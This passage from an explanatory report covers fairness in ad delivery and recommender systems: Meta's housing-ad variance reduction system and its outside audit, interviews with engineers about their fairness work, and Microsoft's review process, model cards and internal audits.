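"Variance" here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. It is the distance between two sets of percentages. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience received in the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. Then

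Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is half of 10% + 10%, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. For race, the sum covers Black, Hispanic and White users and everyone else. Meta estimates race with BISG, from surnames and postcodes.

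The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose a target audience has 100 men and 100 women, and last month the men saw 200 ads each and the women 300. Women's eligible ratio is 60%, so an ad that divided its impressions equally between men and women would have a variance of 10%. This is a reasonable way to account for time spent on the site, but the ratio is calculated from the audience the advertiser chose, so an ad aimed at a mostly White area has a mostly White baseline.

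Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) say the standard can be interpreted as either of two familiar metrics in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, the engineers' own account of the VRS. If meeting the advertiser's criteria makes someone "qualified" to see the ad, the standard resembles equal opportunity. If the criteria are only a rough guess at who might be interested, it is closer to demographic parity.

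### How it changes the bids

The VRS changes one part of an ad's total bid in Meta's auctions:

total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

The advertiser bid is how much the advertiser values showing the ad to this person, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience of the ad. Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 2 cents and a quality bid of 0.5 cents, for a total of 2.5 cents. If the best rival ad has a total of 2.8 cents, the housing ad loses. Multiplying its advertiser bid by 1.2 raises its total to 2.9 cents, and it wins.

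A learned controller decides when to change the multiplier:

1. Another model has already summarised each user's activity as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its inputs exclude gender, race and anything Meta derived from them.
2. The controller takes the embedding and the ad's latest variance figures, which show which groups have received too few impressions so far.
3. One controller for gender and one for race each vote on whether to raise the bid. If they disagree, the bid isn't raised.
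4. To raise a bid, the system uses a fixed multiplier that would have put a housing ad at the top of past auctions about 40% of the time. In one version it leaves all other bids alone. In another it lowers them, by enough to put the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time.

In the second version, a bid goes up only if both controllers would raise it, and otherwise goes down. An ad that has reached too few women and too few Black users could therefore bid less for a White woman than it would have without the VRS.

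The controller has to learn which users to favour without data on anyone's race or gender. After each batch of impressions in training, it receives a score, which is the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served ones. If women are under-served and 7 of 10 impressions go to women, the score is 4. The controller is trained to predict each batch's score by adding up one number per user. Over many batches, it learns which patterns of activity are common in which group, and in effect uses activity as a proxy for gender and race.

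Meta adds random noise to the group counts before using them. This technique, differential privacy, makes it hard to work out one person's estimated race from a change in the totals. The noise matters less as an ad runs longer. If it is typically about 5 impressions in each batch of 50, it amounts to 10% of the first batch. After 100 batches, the errors have partly cancelled out, and the total is off by about 50 in 5,000, or 1%. The counts used by the VRS are therefore least accurate for small campaigns.

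In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues question whether the benefits of the noise outweigh its drawbacks. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same guess about that person's race. Meta can also attribute any discrepancy an auditor finds to the noise. Imana and colleagues add that Meta disclosed neither the batch size nor the strength of the privacy guarantee, even to the outside reviewer, although the reviewer reports that its agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise parameters.

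### Meta's test and the reviewer's reports

Meta tried the VRS in a simulator, then ran a two-week A/B test. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, among ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

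The live results were worse in every case. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute this to the demands of running the system at full scale and to a simulator that doesn't fully reproduce real auctions. Reductions were smaller for race than for gender, perhaps because the system has to estimate race and divides it into four groups. The paper reports only relative changes, and its test results don't cover what advertisers paid or how many people saw the ads.

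The settlement sets targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The consulting firm Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, checks whether Meta meets them. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, the fifth reporting period.

| | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
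| Gender, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by a few percentage points. It didn't publish how skewed the ads would have been without the VRS, but the results allow a rough estimate. If the system worked as well in 2024 as the better version did in the A/B test, about 27% of ads would have exceeded 10% for gender without it, and about 35% for race.

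Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, but it did build an artificial dataset with an average of nearly 10 million users a day and used it to test how Meta samples audiences, estimates race and adds noise.

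Some of Meta's choices affected the results slightly, but not enough to make it miss a target. When Guidehouse raised Meta's 50% cut-off for BISG to 60% in the artificial data, the share of ads within 10% for race rose by about 2 points, and the share within 5% fell by up to 2 points. Meta also estimates each ad's eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, and some samples were too small. When Guidehouse counted the worst-affected ads as failures, only one coverage figure for ads with at least 300 impressions changed, by 0.1 points.

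### What the outside audit found

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. Meta's public statements suggest that the label switches the system on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules, so the researchers instead used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly White men, which would give the VRS a skew to correct.

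Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours. The target audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The researchers ran 36 pairs, testing each of six ads separately for race and gender, with three audiences per test.

The VRS clearly reduced the variance for race. The variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without the VRS, but with it, all 18 were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. There was less variance to reduce for gender, because 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5% without the VRS.

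Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of all their ads with the VRS on. That audience was 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is somewhat circular, because ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also checked the people on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, and they were 43% Black and 45% men, which is almost the same baseline. The race result is also stronger because it uses the race in people's voter records, so it shows that the VRS changed who saw the ads by recorded race, not just by Meta's estimates.

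The VRS narrowed the gap, but it also cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. This is probably because the system, by design, bids more for people whom the ad would otherwise have lost to a rival and passes up some of the people it could have reached cheaply.

For the hair product, the researchers also compared reach group by group, in three pairs for race and three for gender. In four of the six, both groups' reach fell. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. This is levelling down, since the gap narrowed but nobody saw the ad more. (The version of the paper first published contained wrong figures for men's reach and costs. The researchers corrected them and say their conclusions didn't change.)

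The hair ad also shows that the VRS can reduce a group's exposure to an ad as well as increase it. Black users had been seeing the ad more often than the baseline implied, so the system showed it to fewer of them. It would do the same with a housing ad that Black users were seeing more often than the baseline. The settlement calls for this, but people may not expect it from a remedy for housing discrimination.

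Job and credit ads got much less correction. The researchers ran the hair ad again with each of Meta's labels, on three audiences.

| Label | Share of Black users in the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%, the limit that applies to housing ads. The settlement sets no targets for employment and credit ads, and Meta has published none, so it may allow more variance there. The evidence comes from only one ad, but the result was consistent across all three audiences. It suggests that Meta's voluntary extension of the VRS reduced variance far less than the court-supervised version.

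I would trust the finding on race variance more than the exact figures for reach and cost.

The two ads in each pair had to go to different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers could have affected one more than the other. The ads also had tiny budgets and ran for only one day, while the results in Meta's A/B test took about two weeks to settle. A large campaign over several weeks could lose more or less reach than these ads did.

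### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues identify three reasons Meta can meet the settlement's targets without greatly improving access to housing ads. The first is that variance is calculated from impressions rather than people reached. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions, so the variance is zero if the baseline is also evenly split. The researchers recommend counting the people reached.

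Coverage also counts all ads equally, whether they have 1,000 impressions or a million. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads and choose which ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers took 32,867 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures, and assumed that housing ads vary similarly in size. The largest 19% of these ads had 79% of the impressions. Leaving them out would exempt about four times as many impressions as leaving out 19% at random.

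Nobody has shown that Meta exempts its largest campaigns. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it, because coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small, so the figures can't rule out exemptions for the very largest ones. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large advertisers, and having the reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

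Finally, the targets don't prohibit levelling down. Requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions would help, but someone would have to pay for the extra impressions, and the researchers think Meta should bear part of that cost.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the VRS covers only race and gender, although housing law also protects other traits, such as disability and national origin. The VRS also checks race and gender separately. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, all equally active. An ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance on both measures, even though no Black woman would see it.

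### Splitting the budget instead

To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people in each racial and gender group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Splitting is also easy to explain to an advertiser. The results are good evidence that the VRS costs more than it needs to, at least for small campaigns. They don't show that splitting adds no cost, because they don't compare it with an ordinary ad.

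The researchers don't present budget splitting as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, as Corpus and Koenecke found when they split a Google campaign by gender. The number of campaigns also multiplies with each added trait. And most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to divide the audience for them. It already estimates race for the VRS, but only to produce group totals. To split budgets by race, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race and choose their ads accordingly, which the VRS was designed to avoid.

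### After court oversight

Under its terms, the settlement ended on 27 June 2026. Meta's obligations, the court's power to enforce them and the government's promise not to sue expired with it. The government had permanently given up its claims about Meta's conduct before the settlement, but it could bring a new case about later conduct.

Neither side appears to have announced an extension. Meta doesn't seem to have said whether it still uses the VRS, or to have replied publicly to the audit. Public reporting had dwindled well before the settlement ended. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. On a four-month schedule, about five more should have followed. Austin promised in his post to publish the reports as they came out, but the post was last updated in December 2023.

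Some restrictions on advertisers outlived the settlement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, recorded on 9 July 2026 that Meta still required US advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads and to use restricted targeting for them. But those rules limit the audience an advertiser can choose, while the VRS governs which people in that audience Meta shows the ad to.

Outsiders could check without Meta's help whether the VRS is still running. Running three more pairs of the hair-product ad, with and without the housing label, would cost $120. If the label no longer reduced the share of Black users from above 60% to about 43%, that would probably mean Meta had weakened the system or turned it off.

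## How engineering teams handle fairness day to day

A court-approved settlement specified how Meta's engineers had to measure bias in housing ads and how far they had to reduce it. Most teams have no such target, and companies publish little about how their engineers handle fairness day to day. Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers' interviews with anonymous practitioners.

In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers who build recommender systems at seven companies, each of which serves over a billion customers a year. The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, so they may not describe fairness teams that companies have reorganised since.

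### From the first data to the live model

A project starts with a request for data, and fairness first comes up when the legal team reviews that request. The team tells the engineers which features regulation or company policy forbids them to use, such as sensitive attributes.

The engineers then guess what might be wrong with the data and write metrics to test their guesses. They rely on experience and metrics from earlier projects, and rarely cite research. One engineer called the first metrics "intuition-based". On a video site, for example, an engineer who has seen new accounts disappear from a feed might measure how many views go to accounts less than a month old. This is a sensible start, but it will reveal only the kind of problem the engineer already expects.

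Building and testing the model takes more than half of the engineers' time. Before release, they run their metrics on stored data and check the results by hand for anything unexpected, usually in several rounds. "It is not fun," one engineer said. They also expect to miss things, because offline tests can't show how users will react.

The company then tries the model on real users, and the fairness team typically joins only at this point. All 11 engineers said their company had such a team, under various names. The team comments on the model, following its own guidelines, and most of the engineers could decide whether to take its advice. One said that engineers would normally follow advice to remove a single feature, but anything that took a lot of work needed a "broader discussion". This favours fixes that take little work, such as removing one feature, which is often ineffective because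 other features can act as proxies for it.

Engineers stay responsible for a model after release. They treat outages as emergencies, but they don't treat fairness problems that way. They keep finding fairness problems because users behave in ways nobody predicted. One engineer described repeatedly correcting a released model with new data from its users, and admitted that this risked "some confirmatory bias". This is a feedback loop, because the model's own recommendations shape the new data.

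### Why each system gets its own metrics

In a typical project, the engineers started with existing fairness metrics but ended up writing more than five new ones, partly because different products call for different standards. US law forbids racial discrimination in job recommendations but not in recommendations on a dating site, so a team has to check whether a metric used for one still makes sense for the other. The engineers said that even where the law sets a goal, they had no standard tools for reaching it.

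A single system can also need several metrics. One engineer said that every module required different "debiasing", with aims ranging from stopping popular items from gaining ever more exposure to serving all groups of users equally well. Another engineer's examples included the platform ranking products lower when they are artificially cheap because a government subsidises them to win market share, which is closer to competition policy than to discrimination. These aims don't have to conflict, unlike the metrics in the impossibility theorems, but engineers have to divide their working hours among them.

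Most published metrics compare a few groups, but two of the engineers talked about thousands. If a team compared 2,000 groups with the average user at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 100 would appear to get different treatment by chance alone. Many groups also have too little data for a reliable comparison. Someone therefore has to choose which groups to check and whose interests to put first, and one engineer saw no convincing standard procedure for these trade-offs.

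Yan and colleagues describe similar trouble in two studies by Smith and colleagues, who interviewed staff at a microlending platform and at an unnamed company with a commercial recommender system. Both groups struggled with competing interests. Staff at the unnamed company also had to decide whether to measure fairness over all recommendations or only the top ones. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) reports on interviews and a design study that produced a preliminary guide to choosing a metric. A guide can help a team choose how far down a list to measure, but the company still has to decide whose interests come first.

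Smith and colleagues also point out that a fairness correction can expose creators to harassment from people outside their intended audience. A team that treats more exposure as fairer could therefore miss harm to the people it wants to help. LinkedIn looked for this kind of harm when it raised women's scores in People Also Viewed, but many teams may lack the data or time to do so.

The engineers also worried about published methods for reducing bias. One said of using them on a live system, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Google's trouble with adversarial training suggests this fear is reasonable.

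Some of the new metrics are probably unnecessary. About half of the engineers had trouble reusing fairness metrics their own company had already developed. The old code usually still exists, but often nobody recorded the reasons behind it. Suppose a metric leaves out users with fewer than 20 views. The engineer who wrote it may have found their results too noisy, or may have wanted to exclude fake accounts that were a problem on one product. An engineer on another product can't tell whether to keep the rule, and writing a new metric may be quicker than finding out.

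Companies have standard ways to record and approve changes to code, but much less support for recording why an engineer chose a fairness metric. Yan and colleagues call this "documentation debt". As a result, two systems at the same company may have to meet different standards even though nobody decided that they should. One engineer liked the idea of documenting fairness work but didn't know how specific to be.

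All 11 engineers said they spent at most 10% of their time on fairness. In a 40-hour week, that is up to four hours for writing metrics, searching for problems and talking to the fairness team. Most thought more time could help but were neutral about getting it. One wished for more time but understood why the company preferred work on "important" metrics.

### Lawyers, fairness teams and the people in between

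The engineers got on much better with lawyers than with fairness teams. One said of the lawyers, "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no.'" The lawyers also explained the risks behind their decisions. Fairness teams sometimes commented on an outdated design, or warned that part of a model might introduce bias without explaining why. The engineers thought some of the fairness teams' advice was right but impossible to follow.

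Vocabulary also caused trouble when members of fairness teams who came from psychology or communication used terms the engineers didn't know. But different backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, because one engineer had to ask what a fairness team meant by "inductive bias from recommender systems", and inductive bias is a machine-learning term.

Timing probably matters as well, because lawyers see a project at the start, while the fairness team arrives after many decisions and has to ask what the project's abbreviations mean. Engineers wanted fairness teams to join earlier, and Yan and colleagues recommend it. That should reduce comments on outdated designs. It won't make the fairness team's advice as clear as a lawyer's, because the team can't answer "Do new creators get a fair share of views?" with a yes or no, as a lawyer can with "May the model use gender?"

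Earlier research often describes lawyers as an obstacle. Andrus and colleagues, for example, heard that lawyers worried about creating evidence against the company. Both accounts can be true because the people in them wanted data for different purposes. Yan and colleagues' engineers were building a model, and the lawyers told them what data to leave out. Many of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees wanted demographic data to measure bias. Engineers can easily follow an instruction not to use race when building a model, but without data on race they may be unable to test the model for racial bias.

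In many companies, a few employees volunteer to translate between teams. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought more about how customers would experience it. One product manager used some regular staff meetings to have everyone review the model's false positives and false negatives together. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained metrics such as equalized odds through real situations.

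Others attached fairness to something their colleagues already accepted. One company repeatedly rejected a data scientist's fairness checklist. A teammate then suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy form that every product team had to complete before launch. This worked, and more colleagues became interested in fairness, though the data scientist doubted the arrangement could last.

The product manager who ran the joint meetings also began scoring models from 1 to 10, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". A model with no fairness analysis got a low score, so a team could raise its score by producing an analysis, even if the model became no fairer. Many participants doubted such numbers but found them the easiest way to persuade engineers.

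Much of this translating is voluntary and unrecognised. One engineer used spare time to write an introduction to fairness, which the company then gave to all new employees. Keeping it up to date with research sometimes took several major revisions in a week. When a user-experience specialist scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that. The engineers Yan and colleagues studied all had a specialist team and still struggled to understand its advice, so companies that hire specialists seem to need translators as well.

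### What changed after 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 companies and a survey of 267 people. Teams mostly reacted to complaints, and one engineer said they would learn of a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Only about 70 people were asked about metrics, and 23% of them said it was very accurate that their team had fairness metrics or targets.

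Teams often improvised their fixes. When image-captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its developers made it write "healthcare professional" for both doctors and nurses. Another developer wanted to add pictures of celebrities the software failed to recognise, but nobody on the team knew what all of them looked like. A web search team tried showing more varied results for "CEO", then learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical to manipulate search results. Fixes that censored certain outputs sometimes harmed other groups of users.

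By 2022, the work was better organised at the companies in Yan and colleagues' study. Every engineer had a fairness team to consult and described fairness as an explicit requirement of the job, whereas Holstein and colleagues' interviewees had often worked on it in their own time. Writing fairness metrics had become routine. But engineers still discovered problems after release and still found that metrics from research didn't fit their products.

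Sharing work between teams was already difficult in 2019. Some of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed had met with other teams in their company to compare methods, but one said that each problem had nuances that made a general test hard to design. Better documentation would save engineers some work, but it probably wouldn't give them one set of metrics for every product.

Holstein and colleagues' interviewees usually tried to fix the data first, while Yan and colleagues' engineers spent most of their time on the model. The kind of product may explain the difference. A captioning team can buy more photographs of an under-represented group, but a recommender system is trained on its users' behavior, which a company can't simply buy more of.

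Many smaller teams seem to handle fairness much as the big companies' teams did in 2019. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (December 2025). Most worked in teams of 4 to 12. Sixteen left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines, while four treated it as a core value. Ten said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements.

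Only two or three of the 26 used explicit fairness metrics (the paper's tables give different counts), and many others relied on ordinary measures such as accuracy. One said a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. However, overall accuracy can hide errors in small groups.

de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, interviewed 22 people on four AI projects in June and July 2024. One participant's team realised that its model recognised only actions performed by white people. Remedies included collecting more varied data, retraining models and hiring more diverse teams. Another participant called the response to a bias problem "crisis management", which meant making clear to people that the product was still in development.

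### What engineers say and what they do

All 11 engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues spent at most 10% of their time on fairness. Eleven interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if the researchers had chosen the engineers at random, up to about a quarter of all such engineers could be spending more than 10%. The researchers found them through social media, direct emails and referrals rather than at random.

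People who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Holstein and colleagues deliberately contacted teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Contacts often declined because they feared leaks to the press or revealing trade secrets. If Yan and colleagues' volunteers were also unusually interested in fairness, the typical engineer may spend even less time on it than those volunteers did.

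Boufaied and colleagues reduced this problem by not mentioning fairness when they recruited. That may be one reason so many of their participants gave fairness low priority, though small teams may also do less about it than big companies. They found no meaningful differences between regions, roles or levels of seniority, and took this as a sign that the shortcomings are industry-wide. But with 26 participants across 23 countries, they could easily have missed real differences.

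How researchers ask about fairness can also affect the answers. Yan and colleagues first asked general questions about a recent project, to learn how central fairness was before they mentioned it. Boufaied and colleagues gave a definition and examples to participants who didn't know the term. One of these participants then gave much fuller answers, perhaps partly because of the explanation.

Yan and colleagues also heard only the engineers' side. Members of a fairness team might say that engineers invite them too late or ignore good advice. Anonymity helps people speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what they say with what their companies publish. LinkedIn's 2023 framework, for example, gives engineers a default standard and a fixed order of steps, the kind of guidance some engineers in the study wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether LinkedIn was one of the seven companies,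 or how closely its engineers follow the framework.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues observed 11 participants who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring, then explored the toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 and tried to use one of them to check the model and make it fairer. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether other features might be proxies for them.

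The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the task. Of the seven who first planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting categories, such as whether a pupil would pass, because the toolkits supported that better. This could matter to a school with limited tutoring hours, because a pupil who narrowly fails and one who fails badly would fall into the same category. Participants said they wanted advice from experts on education or law to adapt the analysis to the problem, but most then copied code directly from the toolkits' examples.

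The one-hour session may have caused some of this haste. But Deng and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 14 of 24 people said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it.

Only one of the 11 people in the toolkit exercise worked for a large technology company. Engineers at the biggest platforms have specialists to consult, so they might make fewer of these mistakes. They might also have less use for the toolkits. One participant needed methods for a recommender system, and neither toolkit had any.

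## Internal reviews before and after release

Most of the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed could decide whether to follow a fairness team's advice. A formal review leaves engineers less choice, because the product team must answer set questions about what it is building and named reviewers must approve the answers. Microsoft has published unusually detailed documents about its reviews, including a fictional example that follows one product through the process.

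### One product through Microsoft's process

In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the rules its product teams had to follow. Before development started, a team had to complete an impact assessment, a form describing the planned system and the people it could affect, and get it approved. The team then had to update the form at least once a year, whenever it added a new intended use, and before each new stage of release.

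In a guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) fills in parts of it for HEROS, an imaginary system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. Combined with the Standard, the steps are:

1. The team lists every use it can think of. It intends HEROS for allocating beds and scheduling nurses. It also records uses it doesn't support, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a stay longer than the prediction.
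2. It compares these uses with Microsoft's three triggers for a "sensitive use": a serious effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. HEROS qualifies, so the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements.
3. It looks for groups at risk. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they couldn't afford longer ones, so HEROS might predict short stays for them even when they are very ill.
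4. It chooses a fairness goal, a metric and the largest acceptable gap between groups, then tests the system.
5. The reviewers named on the form sign it off.
6. After release, the team repeats its tests and watches for complaints and failures.

The fairness goal chosen in step 4 affects which problems a test can reveal. Suppose low-income patients need five days in hospital on average but leave after three because of the cost. A model that predicts three days for them is accurate, so it could pass a test under the Standard's first fairness goal, which covers how well a system works for each group. The HEROS team chooses the second goal, which covers how a system distributes resources and opportunities. A test under that goal could show that poorer patients get a bed for three days while equally ill patients with more money get one for five.

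The third goal covers stereotyping, demeaning people and leaving groups out. Teams must test for these harms but don't have to set a numerical limit. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing them are less advanced.

A product that misses a fairness target can still launch, but the team has to reconsider its data and design, ask a lawyer how to handle trade-offs, document any factors that justify the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. The people who approve the product have most of the power to stop it. Some sensitive uses have extra quality requirements, and the Office of Responsible AI decides what happens if the system can't meet them.

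The team also sets its own target. If HEROS has a gap of 12 percentage points, it would pass if the team allowed 15 but fail if the team allowed 5. The reviewers therefore need to question the target as well as the result.

### What the newest report counts

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes separate requirements for models, for platforms that customers build on, and for finished applications. Some rules apply to every product, and others apply only in particular situations, such as when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the new text, so outsiders can't check how much of the 2022 fairness section remains.

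Microsoft's reviewers handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports more than 1,300 for 2024. The sensitive-use team received over 450 cases in the same 12 months to June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019.

These figures count submissions. Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't include how many products the reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so the figures show that the reviewers are busy but not how strict they are. Some individual refusals have become public. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time face recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling this use "premature".

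The case studies in the 2026 report give more detail, but little of it concerns bias. The sensitive-use review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, focused on harmful content, accuracy and attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. The agent does refuse requests to profile people by protected characteristics. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, but Microsoft gives no results by sex, race or language.

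The teams developing Microsoft's image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 were mainly concerned about violence, nudity and child safety. The case study doesn't mention stereotyped pictures, the problem Google was trying to correct when Gemini went wrong. Microsoft's central testing platform includes benchmarks for "fair representation of people", so the company may have tested for stereotypes without publishing the results.

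When it launched the 2022 Standard, Microsoft (2022) discussed a 2020 academic study of speech recognition from several large companies, which had found error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft admitted that its tests before release hadn't covered the diversity of people's speech well enough, brought in a sociolinguist, and set out to collect more varied recordings. Its later tests of speech transcription by the Phi-4 model compared gender and age groups in several languages and found "very minimal differences". That is encouraging, but the 2025 report doesn't mention a comparison by dialect, which would have been closer to the original problem.

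All these documents describe what teams should do, but outsiders can't tell how often they do it. Microsoft's rules require the first review before development, but the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study usually met their fairness team only when a model was nearly ready for live tests. There is some outside checking. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is evidence that a company has a working management process, but it doesn't establish that a product treats groups equally.

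Google wrote in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025 that it has a similar approval process, in which executives with expertise in responsible AI examine test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding on a launch. Like Microsoft, Google doesn't seem to publish a refusal rate. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, out of concern that the system could perpetuate racial and gender bias.

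### Model cards, datasheets and checklists

Reviewers depend heavily on what a team has written down. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a standard summary for models. A model card lists a model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and its results for different groups and combinations of groups. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first released in 2018, proposes a similar document for datasets. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses to avoid.

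Here is a short model card for the moderation classifier from earlier, with invented details about its use and labels.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flagging posts for a human reviewer, who decides whether to remove them |
| Use to avoid | Removing posts automatically |
| Test data | 1,000 posts from group A and 1,000 from group B |
| Precision and recall | 0.8 for both groups |
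| False positive rate | 20% for group A, 5% for group B |
| Known weakness | Few of the people who labelled the posts knew group A's slang |

A card with only overall results would give a false positive rate of about 11% and hide the difference between the groups.

Checklists prompt a team to discuss fairness problems while it can still fix them. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes one developed with 48 practitioners, which covers a project from the first idea to changes after launch. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn improvised fairness work into a regular process and support employees who raise concerns, but they worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking.

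### An internal audit

In an internal audit, employees outside the product team check its work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure with five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. For the moderation classifier, it might go like this:

1. Scoping: the auditors compare the planned use with the company's principles. One principle is that users shouldn't lose posts because of the dialect they write in.
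2. Mapping: they identify the people who build the classifier and the people it affects, and interview some of them. They learn that the product team now wants the classifier to remove posts automatically, which the model card advises against.
3. Collecting documents: they ask for the model card and the datasheet. There is no datasheet, so they record that as a problem.
4. Testing: people who know group A's slang recheck the 400 posts that counted as correct removals and find that 60 were harmless. The false positive rate for group A rises from 20% to about 29%, and precision falls from 0.8 to 0.68. The auditors rate this failure as both likely and serious.
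5. Reflection: the auditors report their findings, and the product team agrees to keep human reviewers, relabel its data and test again before launch.

An outside auditor could not have done most of this, because it requires access to the labels and the team's plans. But internal auditors work for the company whose product they judge. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and see internal audits as a complement to external ones.

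### Whether the documents change decisions

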